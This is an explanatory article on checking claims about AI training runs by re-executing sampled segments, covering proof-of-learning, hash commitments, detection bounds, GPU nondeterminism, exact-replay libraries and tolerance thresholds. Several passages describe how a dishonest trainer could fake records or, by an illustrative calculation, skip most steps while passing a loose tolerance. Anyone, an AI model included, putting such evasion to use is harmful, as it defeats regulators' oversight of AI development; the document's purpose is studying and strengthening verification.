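# Verifying AI training by re-execution on analog and photonic hardware

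## How a training run is checked by computing part of it again

Verification by re-execution is a way to check claims about how an artificial intelligence model was trained. The trainer (many papers say "prover") saves records during the run. An outside verifier later picks some short stretches of the run, recomputes them from the records and compares the results. The method assumes that the same computation, done twice, gives nearly the same answer. Digital chips come close to meeting that assumption, but analog and photonic chips, which multiply numbers by passing electric current or light through physical devices, do not. As of October 2026 there appears to be no published scheme for verifying training on such chips, so any account of how it could work has to combine two separate literatures and derive what they don't cover.

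Suppose a company announces that it trained a language model on a licensed collection of text using 10^24 arithmetic operations. The finished model is a very long list of numbers, and an outsider cannot reliably determine the training data or the amount of computation from it. Inspecting the data center does not help much either. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for a beneficial purpose and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. The outsider therefore needs evidence about the computation itself.

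The outsider Shavit has in mind is either a government that enforces rules on companies within its borders or a state that wants to know whether another state is keeping an agreement. The rules could limit the total computation in a run, forbid certain training data (code for cyberattacks, for example) or require approval for models that score above some level on a benchmark. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that without verification, states may be unable to make agreements they would otherwise want. They note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys options for regulators and treaty inspectors, including the replay of logged training segments.

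Shavit gives four reasons why repeating the whole training run fails as a check. The trainer will not want to hand over its data and weights. The second run would take as much compute as the first. Small hardware-level differences would make the two runs drift apart even if both parties were honest. And a dishonest trainer might construct a false record of training that ends at exactly the right weights. Re-executing only a sample of the run solves the compute problem and largely solves the drift problem.

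### Steps, checkpoints and segments

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps, and each step uses one batch of examples from the training data. In the forward pass, the network computes its output for the batch layer by layer; each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A loss function condenses the gap between this output and the desired one into a single number. The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and produces the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The weight update then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

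W_t = W_(t-1) - η · g_(t-1)

W stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. If the learning rate is 0.01, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.498. The next step starts from the updated weights, so an error in one update carries over into every later one.

Even small experiments involve many such steps. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on 50,000 small pictures in batches of 128. Each pass through the data (an epoch) took 390 steps, so the full run of 200 epochs took 78,000 steps.

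A checkpoint is a saved state from which training can continue. The weights alone are usually not enough, because common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, and many training programs alter their examples at random. In *SciCheck* (2026), Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues therefore have the trainer save the weights, the optimizer's state, the order of the batches and the state of the random alterations. A segment is a short run of consecutive steps between two checkpoints. Its result depends only on its starting checkpoint and its batches, so a verifier who has both can recompute steps 40,000 to 40,050 without computing the first 39,999.

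### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues turned this observation into a protocol, and most later schemes for checking training by re-execution descend from it. They had commercial disputes in mind, where a company wants to show that it, and not a thief, trained a model, or a customer wants to check that strangers it paid to do part of a training run actually did it. The trainer's job is almost entirely logging. At every step it records which data points went into the batch, a cryptographic signature of those data points, and settings such as the learning rate. It also saves the weights at regular intervals. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can open it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can later copy the log and claim to have had it first.

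The verifier then proceeds as follows.

1. It checks where the run began. If the trainer claims a fresh start, the verifier applies a statistical test of whether the first weights look like random draws from the stated distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
2. It measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and picks the segments to examine.
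3. For each of these it loads the starting checkpoint, confirms that the data match their signatures, and carries out the logged steps.
4. It measures the distance between the weights it arrives at and the weights in the log, and accepts the segment if the distance is no larger than a tolerance that it fixed beforehand.

The first check, for random starting weights, is strict. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven training steps, when the model was barely better than guessing. A trainer therefore cannot easily present someone else's finished model as a lucky random start.

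Measurements in the same paper show why a verifier has to compare the runs one segment at a time. Jia and colleagues repeated training with the same data order and starting weights, then divided the distance between the original and repeated models by the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, this ratio was about 0.001 after one step and 0.955 after the full 78,000 steps, so the repeated run ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Restarting each segment from a logged checkpoint resets the accumulated error to zero.

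Nguyen and colleagues use a different yardstick, which is more convenient when segments vary in length. Their reproduction error is the distance between the recomputed and the recorded end of a segment, divided by the distance that the recomputed segment moved the weights:

e = ||Ŵ_end - W_end|| / ||Ŵ_end - W_start||

The hat marks the verifier's own result. An exact repetition gives an error of 0, and a value of 0.05 means the disagreement is a twentieth of the movement the segment produced. If a trainer skips a segment and records the same weights at both ends, only the recomputed weights move, so the two distances are equal and the error is exactly 1.

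In the original form of proof-of-learning, the verifier checks the largest weight changes in each epoch rather than randomly chosen segments. Jia and colleagues had in mind a thief who briefly trains a fresh model, splices that record onto a stolen model, and fine-tunes the stolen model a little further. Every step in the combined record is genuine except the large jump between the two models. A verifier who checked 200 random steps out of 78,000 would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump, while one who starts with the largest change finds it at once. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer who knows the verifier will check, say, the five largest changes per epoch can make five legitimate updates larger than the false one, so that the false one goes unchecked. They suggest checking some random steps as well.

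Verifying training for a regulator is harder than settling an ownership dispute. Shavit notes that the thief in proof-of-learning has only the finished model, while a trainer hiding a forbidden run knows the true history and may be willing to use more computation to fake a history than the real run took. He calls the stronger requirement "proof of training transcript" and leaves open how to design a provably secure version. Researchers have since published attacks on the original proof-of-learning protocol.

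### Commitments, and when to draw the sample

A log is worth little if the trainer can edit it after learning what the verifier will examine, so the trainer first commits to its data. It feeds the data into a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a string of 256 bits, and publishes the string. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses commitments to record what data a model learned from, describes them as binding and hiding. A commitment is binding because finding a second input with the same hash is computationally infeasible. It is hiding if the trainer mixes in a random number (a nonce), since otherwise an outsider could guess likely inputs and hash them to see whether they match. The same paper notes that its record layer establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that anyone performed the computation correctly. A trainer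 can still commit to a false record, and the commitment only stops it from changing that record later.

A run produces many checkpoints, and the verifier will want to open only a few. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the verifier check those few with little extra data. The trainer hashes each segment's record separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every record below it. To open one record, the trainer sends the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For example, a run of 78,000 steps in segments of 50 has 1,560 segments. The tree over them has 11 levels of pairing, so the trainer can show that any one record belongs to the committed run by sending 11 hashes, or 352 bytes, along with it, while keeping the other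 1,559 records private.

A hash can't show whether two sets of weights are approximately equal, because a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the hash completely. The trainer therefore has to reveal the recorded end weights, so that the verifier can confirm that they match the commitment and then measure their distance from its own result. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to every training step and challenges some of them. It tries to reduce this problem with what it calls a quasi-geometric commitment for the weights, a fingerprint that a later verifier can compare geometrically with a checkpoint.

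A trainer that knows in advance which segments will be checked can compute those honestly and invent the rest, and the verifier will find nothing wrong. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying outsourced training, therefore lists as a basic assumption that the verifier selects segments at random only after the trainer has finished training and posted its commitments. Nguyen and colleagues propose taking the random numbers from something that does not yet exist when the trainer commits, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger, so that neither side can influence the selection.

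If the verifier waits until the end of the run to draw segments, however, the trainer has to store every checkpoint until then, and Shavit estimates that each may take terabytes for large models. In SciCheck, the trainer posts one root per epoch, learns which of that epoch's segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the others. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in SciCheck's measurements. But as SciCheck points out, if the verifier draws a fixed total of 10 segments and all 10 have come up by the middle of the run, the trainer knows that it can fabricate the second half without risk. SciCheck proposes drawing each segment independently, with the same small probability, so that past draws reveal nothing about future ones. It does not implement this fix, and its experiments drew all the segments at the start.

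### The chance of catching a fabricated run

How many segments does the verifier have to recompute? Let the run consist of M segments, of which the trainer never computed a share s, and let the verifier draw k different segments at random. The first draw lands on an honestly computed segment with probability 1 - s. If it does, one honest segment fewer remains, so the second draw is slightly less likely to land on another, and so on down the line. The probability that all k draws miss the fabricated part is therefore at most (1 - s)^k, and

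probability of catching the run ≥ 1 - (1 - s)^k

Nguyen and colleagues derive this bound and work out the case in which a tenth of the run is fabricated. To catch such a run at least 95% of the time, the verifier must recompute k segments, where 0.9^k ≤ 0.05. This gives k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, so 29 segments suffice. The chance of a miss is 5.2% with 28 segments and 4.7% with 29.

M does not appear in the bound. Twenty-nine segments are enough for a run of 1,560 segments and for a run of a million, and this is what makes spot checks attractive for very large training runs. The price rises when the fabricated share is small. The same formula gives 5 segments for s = 0.5 and 299 for s = 0.01, or roughly 3/s when s is small. If the verifier adopts the independent draws described above, the chance of a miss is at most e^(-sk), where k is now the average number of segments drawn, and an average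 of 30 is enough for s = 0.1. (These further figures are arithmetic from the formulas, not measurements.)

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the bound. They trained small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, stopped some of the runs early, and filled in the rest of the record by repeatedly committing the last genuine checkpoint. The verifier re-executed 10 segments of 50 steps each.

| Share fabricated | Most that should pass, by the bound | Share that passed |
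|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 31–49% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 2–4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from one type of network, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of these, by chance, none of the 10 draws hit the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the trainer had stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps. This partly fabricated segment passed because its reproduction error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. The verifier had to set a wide tolerance because this network did not repeat exactly even on a digital chip. The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts every fabricated segment in the sample as a detection.

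The formula also gives little assurance against a single altered segment, because it bounds only how much of a run a trainer can fake. A trainer who alters one segment to plant a hidden behaviour is caught only if the verifier happens to sample that segment, which had a probability of between 1.5% and 12% in these experiments. The verifier should also confirm that each segment ends where the next one begins and that the last one ends at the delivered model. Otherwise the trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a different model. Nguyen and colleagues note that the committed hashes are sufficient for this check, though their version omits it.

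Honest segments also have to pass the comparison. If each one failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, a verifier who checked 29 segments per run would reject about a quarter of all honest runs, since 1 - 0.99^29 ≈ 0.25. The 1% is only illustrative, but it shows that even a little unexplained disagreement can force the verifier to widen the tolerance.

### What an analog or photonic accelerator does

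Most of the arithmetic in a training step is multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights. A digital chip does this as many separate multiplications and additions, and moving weights between memory and arithmetic units takes much of the time and energy. An analog accelerator stores the weights in a grid of memory cells that also does the multiplication. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes such grids built from resistive memory, in which the conductance of each cell (how easily it lets current through) represents one weight. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents that flow into the same column wire add up, so column j carries the current I_j = Σ_i G_ij · V_i, which is one entry of the product. All the columns produce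 their entries at the same time. A photonic accelerator does the same calculation with light. The strength of the beams represents the inputs, the settings of optical elements that dim the beams or make them interfere represent the weights, and light detectors do the addition. The word "array" covers both kinds of grid.

Ordinary digital electronics surround the array, with converters at the border. Some converters turn digital inputs into voltages or light levels, and others measure the array's output and round it to one of a fixed number of values (256 for an 8-bit converter). Digital logic typically applies the nonlinear functions between layers and keeps track of the training run. Ulmann and colleagues report that conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself, so designers have a reason to keep intermediate results in analog form as long as possible.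 But the backward pass in training suits analog hardware poorly, because mismatches between devices cause errors in the gradient. Computing the layer outputs and their derivatives digitally reduces these errors, but it requires converters between every pair of layers.

Jia and colleagues proposed that a proof of training should be verifiable even on different hardware from the trainer's. This is hard to achieve with analog chips. Ulmann and colleagues list variation between devices, drifting resistance and noise among the obstacles to practical use, and note that one cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one piece of analog hardware to another. Even the trainer's own chip would produce somewhat different results if it reran the same batches from the same checkpoint an hour later. When recomputed weights differ from the recorded ones, the verifier therefore needs a way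 to tell whether the difference comes from the analog hardware or from a dishonest trainer.

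## Exact replay on digital chips

The ResNet-20 runs that ended so far apart in Jia and colleagues' experiments took place on digital chips, where every addition follows an exact rule. Runs like these diverge mainly because chips and programs add the same numbers in different orders. Researchers have found several ways to deal with this, some of which let a verifier repeat a computation bit for bit.

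A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time it runs on the same machine with the same software and inputs, and nondeterministic if the result can vary between such runs. A deterministic computation is also reproducible across machines if different machines, such as two models of graphics chip (GPU), return exactly the same result. Most machine-learning software offers a deterministic mode, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) stress in *OPEN-1B* that a training run can repeat exactly on one GPU and still give a different result on another GPU model.

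### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After each addition the chip rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can represent. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in the 16-bit format FP16:

(65,504 + (-65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + ((-65,504) + 1) = 65,504 + (-65,504) = 0

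The exact sum of -65,504 and 1 is -65,503. FP16 numbers of this size lie 32 apart, so the chip rounds the sum back to -65,504.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms. A GPU splits this sum among many cores and then combines the partial sums. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units, so programs divide the work differently on each. Software libraries also choose among several kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) according to the shape of the matrices, so a different batch size can change the order of addition. The hardware fixes part of this order. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in NVIDIA's Ampere chips add the running total and eight products, then add the next eight products to the result.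 The later Hopper chips add the running total and all sixteen products in one stage.

The chip, the software and the inputs determine all these orders. With atomic addition, however, many threads add their partial results to the same place in memory, each as soon as it finishes, so the order of arrival depends on memory delays, clock speed and even heat. The same program on the same GPU can therefore return different sums.

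### How often digital results repeat

Repeated runs on GPUs give different results less often than talk of "GPU nondeterminism" suggests. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without switching on any deterministic mode. Results were identical to the last bit in nearly every case where the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. In one test, ten runs on each of seven GPU models produced no differences within any model. Two physical cards of the same model also agreed, so the results did not reveal which card produced them, whereas manufacturing variation can identify an individual analog chip.

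The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced the variation to kernels that use atomic addition. One such model, Qwen 3 8B, gave identical results across runs when a different kernel handled the same compressed weights.

The results differed between GPU models, but consistently. The H100 and H200 agreed with each other and always differed from the A100 by the same amount. Cankaya attributes such gaps to differences between chip architectures. However, the A40 and A100, both from the Ampere generation, differed almost as much as the A100 and H100 did (a distance of 0.496 against 0.526). A verifier therefore needs to know the exact GPU model.

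Because results repeat reliably, a verifier with the same GPU model as the trainer can detect any unreported change that alters the arithmetic. On a different GPU model, differences between the chips can mask the change. Cankaya measured this masking by dividing the difference in results when both the setting and the GPU changed by the difference when only the GPU changed. A ratio near 1 means that the changed setting cannot be detected. The table combines these ratios with findings from Cankaya's earlier write-up, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* (2025).

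| Change | Detectable on the same GPU model | Detectable on a different GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention algorithm (how the model relates words to each other) | Yes | Yes (ratio 5 to 10.5) |
| Method of compressing weights to 4 bits | Yes | Yes (21 to 27) |
| Splitting each layer among several GPUs | Yes | No (0.9) |
| Batch size while generating text | Yes, except between some neighbouring sizes | No (1.03) |
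| Batch size while reading the prompt | Only for prompts below about 4,000 tokens | No (1.08) |
| Version of NVIDIA's software | Yes, if the update changed the kernels | Not reported |
| Placing whole layers on different GPUs | No | No |

These experiments covered only inference. Training adds a backward pass and sums gradients across GPUs, and Cankaya notes that it uses atomic addition more often. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the DeepSeek-V4 training software avoids atomic addition by giving each group of GPU cores its own buffer and then adding the buffers in a fixed order. Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical training runs whenever they stayed on one type of GPU.

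### Recording the rounding choices

Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer keep a log to get the same agreement between different GPUs. Both parties compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's output to 32 bits, in the forward and backward passes. The 64-bit results from two GPUs differ only in their last digits, so they round to the same 32-bit number unless they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, which is rare.

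Suppose the parties round to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU computes 2.499 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor's GPU computes 2.501 and rounds up to 3. If the trainer has logged "down", the auditor sees that its own rounding went the other way and takes 2 instead. But always copying the log would introduce errors. If the trainer computes 2.001 and the auditor 1.999, both correctly get 2, the trainer by rounding down and the auditor by rounding up. If the auditor copied "down" here, it would get 1.

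The trainer therefore logs a direction only if a value lies farther than a threshold τ from the number it rounds to, and otherwise logs "ignore". Let ε be the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, and d the largest difference between two GPUs in the output of any one layer for the same input. Srivastava and colleagues require

d < ε and d < 2τ

and found a τ above 0.25ε sufficient for the standard layers of a neural network. With whole numbers ε is 1, so a trainer who set τ just above 0.25 would log 2.499 and ignore 2.001.

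The method was tested on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. The tests consisted of training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The trainer's and the auditor's weights matched exactly, but diverged when rounding was used without the log. The method increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and auditing time by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

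Storage is the larger burden. The compactly encoded log took 91 to 105 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 22 for GPT-2. At 91 megabytes per step, the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would fill about 7 terabytes (calculated from the reported sizes). The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged choices per step, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict which ones.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, object that the errors are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. The method also requires more precise arithmetic than the finished model needs, while developers increasingly train at low precision to save time and memory. Srivastava and colleagues themselves point out that a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could try different roundings of the borderline values and choose among the resulting models. They think it unlikely that the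 trainer could plant a particular hidden behaviour this way, but they leave the question open.

### Fixing the order of operations

Verde, which Arun and colleagues developed at the company Gensyn, settles disputes between contractors who ran the same training job. Each contractor hashes its checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a referee finds the first training step on which the contractors disagree, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The referee reaches the right result as long as one contractor is honest. But two honest contractors with different GPUs would also end up in dispute because their hashes would not match.

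Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible operations. It computes many entries of a matrix product at once but adds up the terms of each entry one at a time, in the same order on every GPU. This leaves some of the chip's parallel hardware idle. Large matrix products took about 35% longer than with the standard software on a T4 GPU and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. This version of RepOps worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on a single GPU.

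Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on a cluster. An auditor can replay any single step on one NVIDIA GPU, ordinary processor or Apple chip and compare the result bit for bit. A fixed order of addition was not enough to achieve this:

- Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always rounds twice.
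- Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, and RepOps makes the other chips do the same.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence.
- The order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact replay across different hardware takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. It lists an overhead of 2% for a deterministic mode that guarantees repeatable results only on the same configuration.

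Rhyner and colleagues work with 4-bit numbers. Fixing the order of additions is not enough to make these results match across chips, since chip makers round the intermediate results differently. CertiSum avoids intermediate rounding, so the sum is exact and the same in every order. It checks whether all the partial sums would fit into the 24 significant bits that the GPU keeps. If so, it accepts the GPU's fast result. If the check fails, or would rarely succeed, it uses a slower exact method. Training a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. At larger input sizes, training took 11.8–60.5% longer than with the inexact 4-bit version.

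### Imitating the GPU

The trainer can also keep its usual fast kernels and leave the extra work to the verifier. Hawkeye imitates NVIDIA's matrix units on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues learned how these units add by feeding them specially chosen inputs. In one test they summed 1, -1 and a tiny number, and kept shrinking the tiny number until it vanished from the result. This showed how many significant bits the unit keeps (24 on Ampere, 25 on Hopper). Other tests revealed the order of addition and showed that the unit cuts off surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The simulator matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The work covers three GPU generations and 8- and 16-bit number formats.

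Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model. It is also slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds for one product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. They argue that an auditor can tolerate this because it has to repeat a computation only once. For training, the delay still adds up. At about 2.7 billion operations per second, and with the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, one step of a billion-weight model on a million tokens would take such a processor about 25 days. A segment of 50 steps would take more than three years. (This is an illustrative calculation, and a version for GPUs could be much faster.)

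Besides single matrix products, Cankaya predicted every bit of a complete forward pass through a language model with 4 billion weights on an A100. Cankaya's emulator failed on very short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's library sometimes uses a proprietary kernel that Cankaya had not decoded. In one such matrix product, 37.9% of the values differed from the emulator's prediction.

### What the trainer has to hold still

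Exact replay with ordinary software requires the verifier to reconstruct the trainer's setup. Cankaya's list includes the GPU model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the versions of all software and the batch size at each forward pass. Changing a single library can prevent an exact match. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, shifted one model's internal values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. Some programs also choose their kernels by timing the alternatives, as Rhyner and colleagues point out, so the same software may use different kernels on the next run.

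This is a serious practical objection for training runs that last months. The trainer will want to fix bugs and replace hardware along the way, and the verifier must be able to recreate each version later. RepOps and CertiSum reduce the number of things to record, but only if the trainer accepts slower kernels. Cankaya sees the same sensitivity as an advantage, because a trainer cannot quietly change the software without changing the results. Much of the record also takes little storage. For example, the batch size adds one whole number per forward pass.

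A trainer can fix or record the causes of all this digital variation. For example, it can replace atomic addition with a sum in a fixed order. It cannot do the same for fresh noise in an analog array. None of these GPU studies tested analog hardware, but this difference follows from the source of the noise. Even if a trainer recorded the chip's serial number, its temperature and every software version, repeating a multiplication would still produce a slightly different current. The trainer can save the converter's reading of the array so that the verifier can continue from there. But that reading exists only after the noise has occurred, so the verifier could not calculate it independently from any list of settings.

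## Accepting results within a tolerance

A verifier that cannot repeat a computation bit for bit can instead check whether its result is close enough to the recorded one. It accepts a training segment if the reproduction error e is smaller than the tolerance δ, where e is the difference between the two results divided by how far the recomputed segment moved the weights.

Honest segments vary in their error, so any tolerance δ can lead the verifier to reject honest work (false rejection) or accept dishonest work (false acceptance). Raising δ makes false rejections rarer but false acceptances more common. A run usually fails if any one of its sampled segments fails, so the verifier has to set δ by the largest error it expects from an honest segment, not the average error.

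### Where the threshold has to lie

In Jia and colleagues' original proof-of-learning protocol, the tolerance must be larger than the largest error of an honest repetition and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models (the reference distance). This works only if the honest error is far smaller than the reference distance. For single training steps, the error was about 0.1% of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 0.2% for the larger ResNet-50.

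Jia and colleagues also tried the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a common training library. Over a full run, it reduced the error of ResNet-20 from 0.955 to 0.569 of the reference distance but made no difference for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-20, restarting from a checkpoint once per epoch kept the error lower than the deterministic mode did, without the slowdown or loss of accuracy.

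However, the reference distance is too loose an upper limit for the tolerance. Suppose that a segment should move the weights by 2% of the reference distance. A trainer who skips the segment and records the same weights at both ends is then wrong by only 2% of the reference distance, so any tolerance above 2% would let the skipped segment pass. If the error is instead divided by the segment's own movement, a skipped segment has e = 1 however short it is, and δ has to stay below 1. An error of 0.001 on Jia and colleagues' scale can therefore be a much larger value of e.

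### Calibrating on an honest run

How large is honest error in practice? In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier find out by training a reference model of its own. The verifier re-executes segments of this run, takes the largest error it sees and multiplies it by ten:

δ = max(10 · e_max, 0.0001)

Tests of the method used three kinds of small network. A multilayer perceptron separated particle-physics signals from background, a convolutional network told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder learned to reconstruct images of handwritten digits. Besides fabricating part of a run, dishonest trainers tampered with training in two ways. Some reversed the sign of 10, 30 or 50% of the gradient's entries at every step, which pushed the corresponding weights in the wrong direction. Others corrupted the same percentages of the training examples by swapping labels or inverting images.

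| Network | Honest runs rejected | Tampered runs rejected | One retraining | Complete verification | Re-executing 10 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0% | 100% | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s |
| Convolutional network | 4.4% | 100% | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s |
| Autoencoder | 0% | 100% | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s |

The times are for networks with about 300,000 weights. Across all sizes, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once, because the verifier's reference run is itself a full training run. That would be prohibitive for a large language model. The formula for δ uses only segment errors, so a verifier could perhaps calibrate faster by running a few segments twice on its own hardware, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

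SciCheck also includes a statistical check that needs no checkpoints. The trainer reports about fifteen statistics for every step, and the verifier compares them with those from its reference run. The most useful statistic measures how much the gradient's entries agree in sign rather than cancel out. If a trainer flips a share s of the signs, this statistic falls to about (1 - 2s)² of its value in an honest run, which is 64% for s = 0.1 and 16% for s = 0.3. With the experiment's settings, the check caught every run with 30% or more of the signs flipped and missed most runs with 10% flipped. It could not detect fabricated runs, in which the trainer copied genuine statistics from earlier in training and added a little noise. Re-execution alone did about as well as the two checks together.

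The convolutional network results indicate that a single reference run gives a poor estimate of the largest honest error. The network's GPU operations do not repeat exactly, and the tolerance δ, set at ten times the largest error in the verifier's reference run, ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the run. Re-execution still rejected about 3% of honest runs, which means that some honest segments had errors more than ten times as large as any in the verifier's own run. At 300,000 weights, three honest runs failed in this way, but none failed when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with new reference runs.

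A tolerance of 0.84 also leaves a dishonest trainer a lot of room. The partly fabricated segment that passed in these experiments had an error of 0.58 after the trainer had left out the last 15 of its 50 steps. If the weights moved in a straight line, leaving out 30% of the steps would give an error of 0.30. If they wandered like a random walk, the error would be √0.30 ≈ 0.55, which is close to the measured value. On the random-walk assumption, a trainer facing a tolerance of 0.84 could leave out 35 steps in every segment of 50, since √0.70 ≈ 0.837. It would pass while doing less than a third of the work it claimed. (This is a calculation that extrapolates from one measured segment, and nobody has tried the attack.)

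Nguyen and colleagues did not test trainers who design their records to pass re-execution, so the tampering experiments don't settle how much tampering such a trainer could hide.

### A tolerance for each operation

After 50 training steps, the distance between two sets of weights combines the errors of many thousands of operations. A verifier can set a much tighter tolerance if it checks a single operation on inputs that both parties agree on. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) develops such a check for inference on rented hardware. As in Verde, a challenger who disagrees with a result narrows the dispute down to one operation. Unlike Verde, which needs exact agreement everywhere else, TAO allows small differences at every operation.

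TAO uses two kinds of tolerance. One comes from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Under this standard, a chip that adds or multiplies two numbers returns the exact result times (1 + r), where r is at most u in size. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. When a chip adds n numbers x_1 to x_n one after another, the errors can build up, but only to

|computed sum - exact sum| ≤ γ · Σ|x_i|, with γ = (n - 1)u / (1 - (n - 1)u)

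This worst-case bound assumes that every rounding error pushes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and have a mean of zero, γ shrinks to about 4u√(n - 1), and the bound holds with probability at least 99.93%. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, this reduces γ from about 2.4 × 10^-4 to about 1.5 × 10^-5, a factor of 16.

The other kind of tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU, then compared the outputs of every operation between each pair of GPUs. A single operation can produce thousands of numbers, so they recorded percentiles of the size of the differences, from the 1st and 5th up to the maximum. They set the tolerance for each percentile at three times its highest value across all inputs and GPU pairs.

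These measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds for the two language models in the study, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, because real rounding errors largely cancel. In Qwen3-8B, typical measured differences were between 10^-6 and 10^-5, while the theoretical bounds were mostly between 10^-3 and 10^-2. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the measured thresholds and theoretical bounds were about equal.

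In a dispute, the provider splits the computation into consecutive parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the earliest one whose output falls outside the measured thresholds. They repeat this process on the chosen part until one operation is left. With two parts per round, this takes 11 to 13 rounds for models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations. If the provider's output for the last operation breaks the theoretical bound, the challenger wins. Otherwise, a committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured thresholds. The vote is reliable only if most members are honest.

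This adds little overhead. The required software settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%, and during a dispute the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model.

Yao and colleagues also attacked their own scheme. The attacker knew all the tolerances and added tiny changes to the outputs of many operations. It tuned these changes so that the model gave a different answer while every operation stayed within its tolerance.

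| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 15–59% of attacks succeeded | 0% | 6–13% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover target answers that were easier or harder to reach. Attacks still failed when Yao and colleagues made the measured thresholds up to three times looser, and none of 1,000 honest inputs per model led to a dispute. These results apply to the types of GPU and software they had calibrated. Yao and colleagues warn that a new chip or software version may exceed the thresholds and cause disputes between honest parties. They suggest extending the scheme to training by first finding the earliest disputed step and then the disputed operation within it, but have not tested this.

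### Adding up small differences

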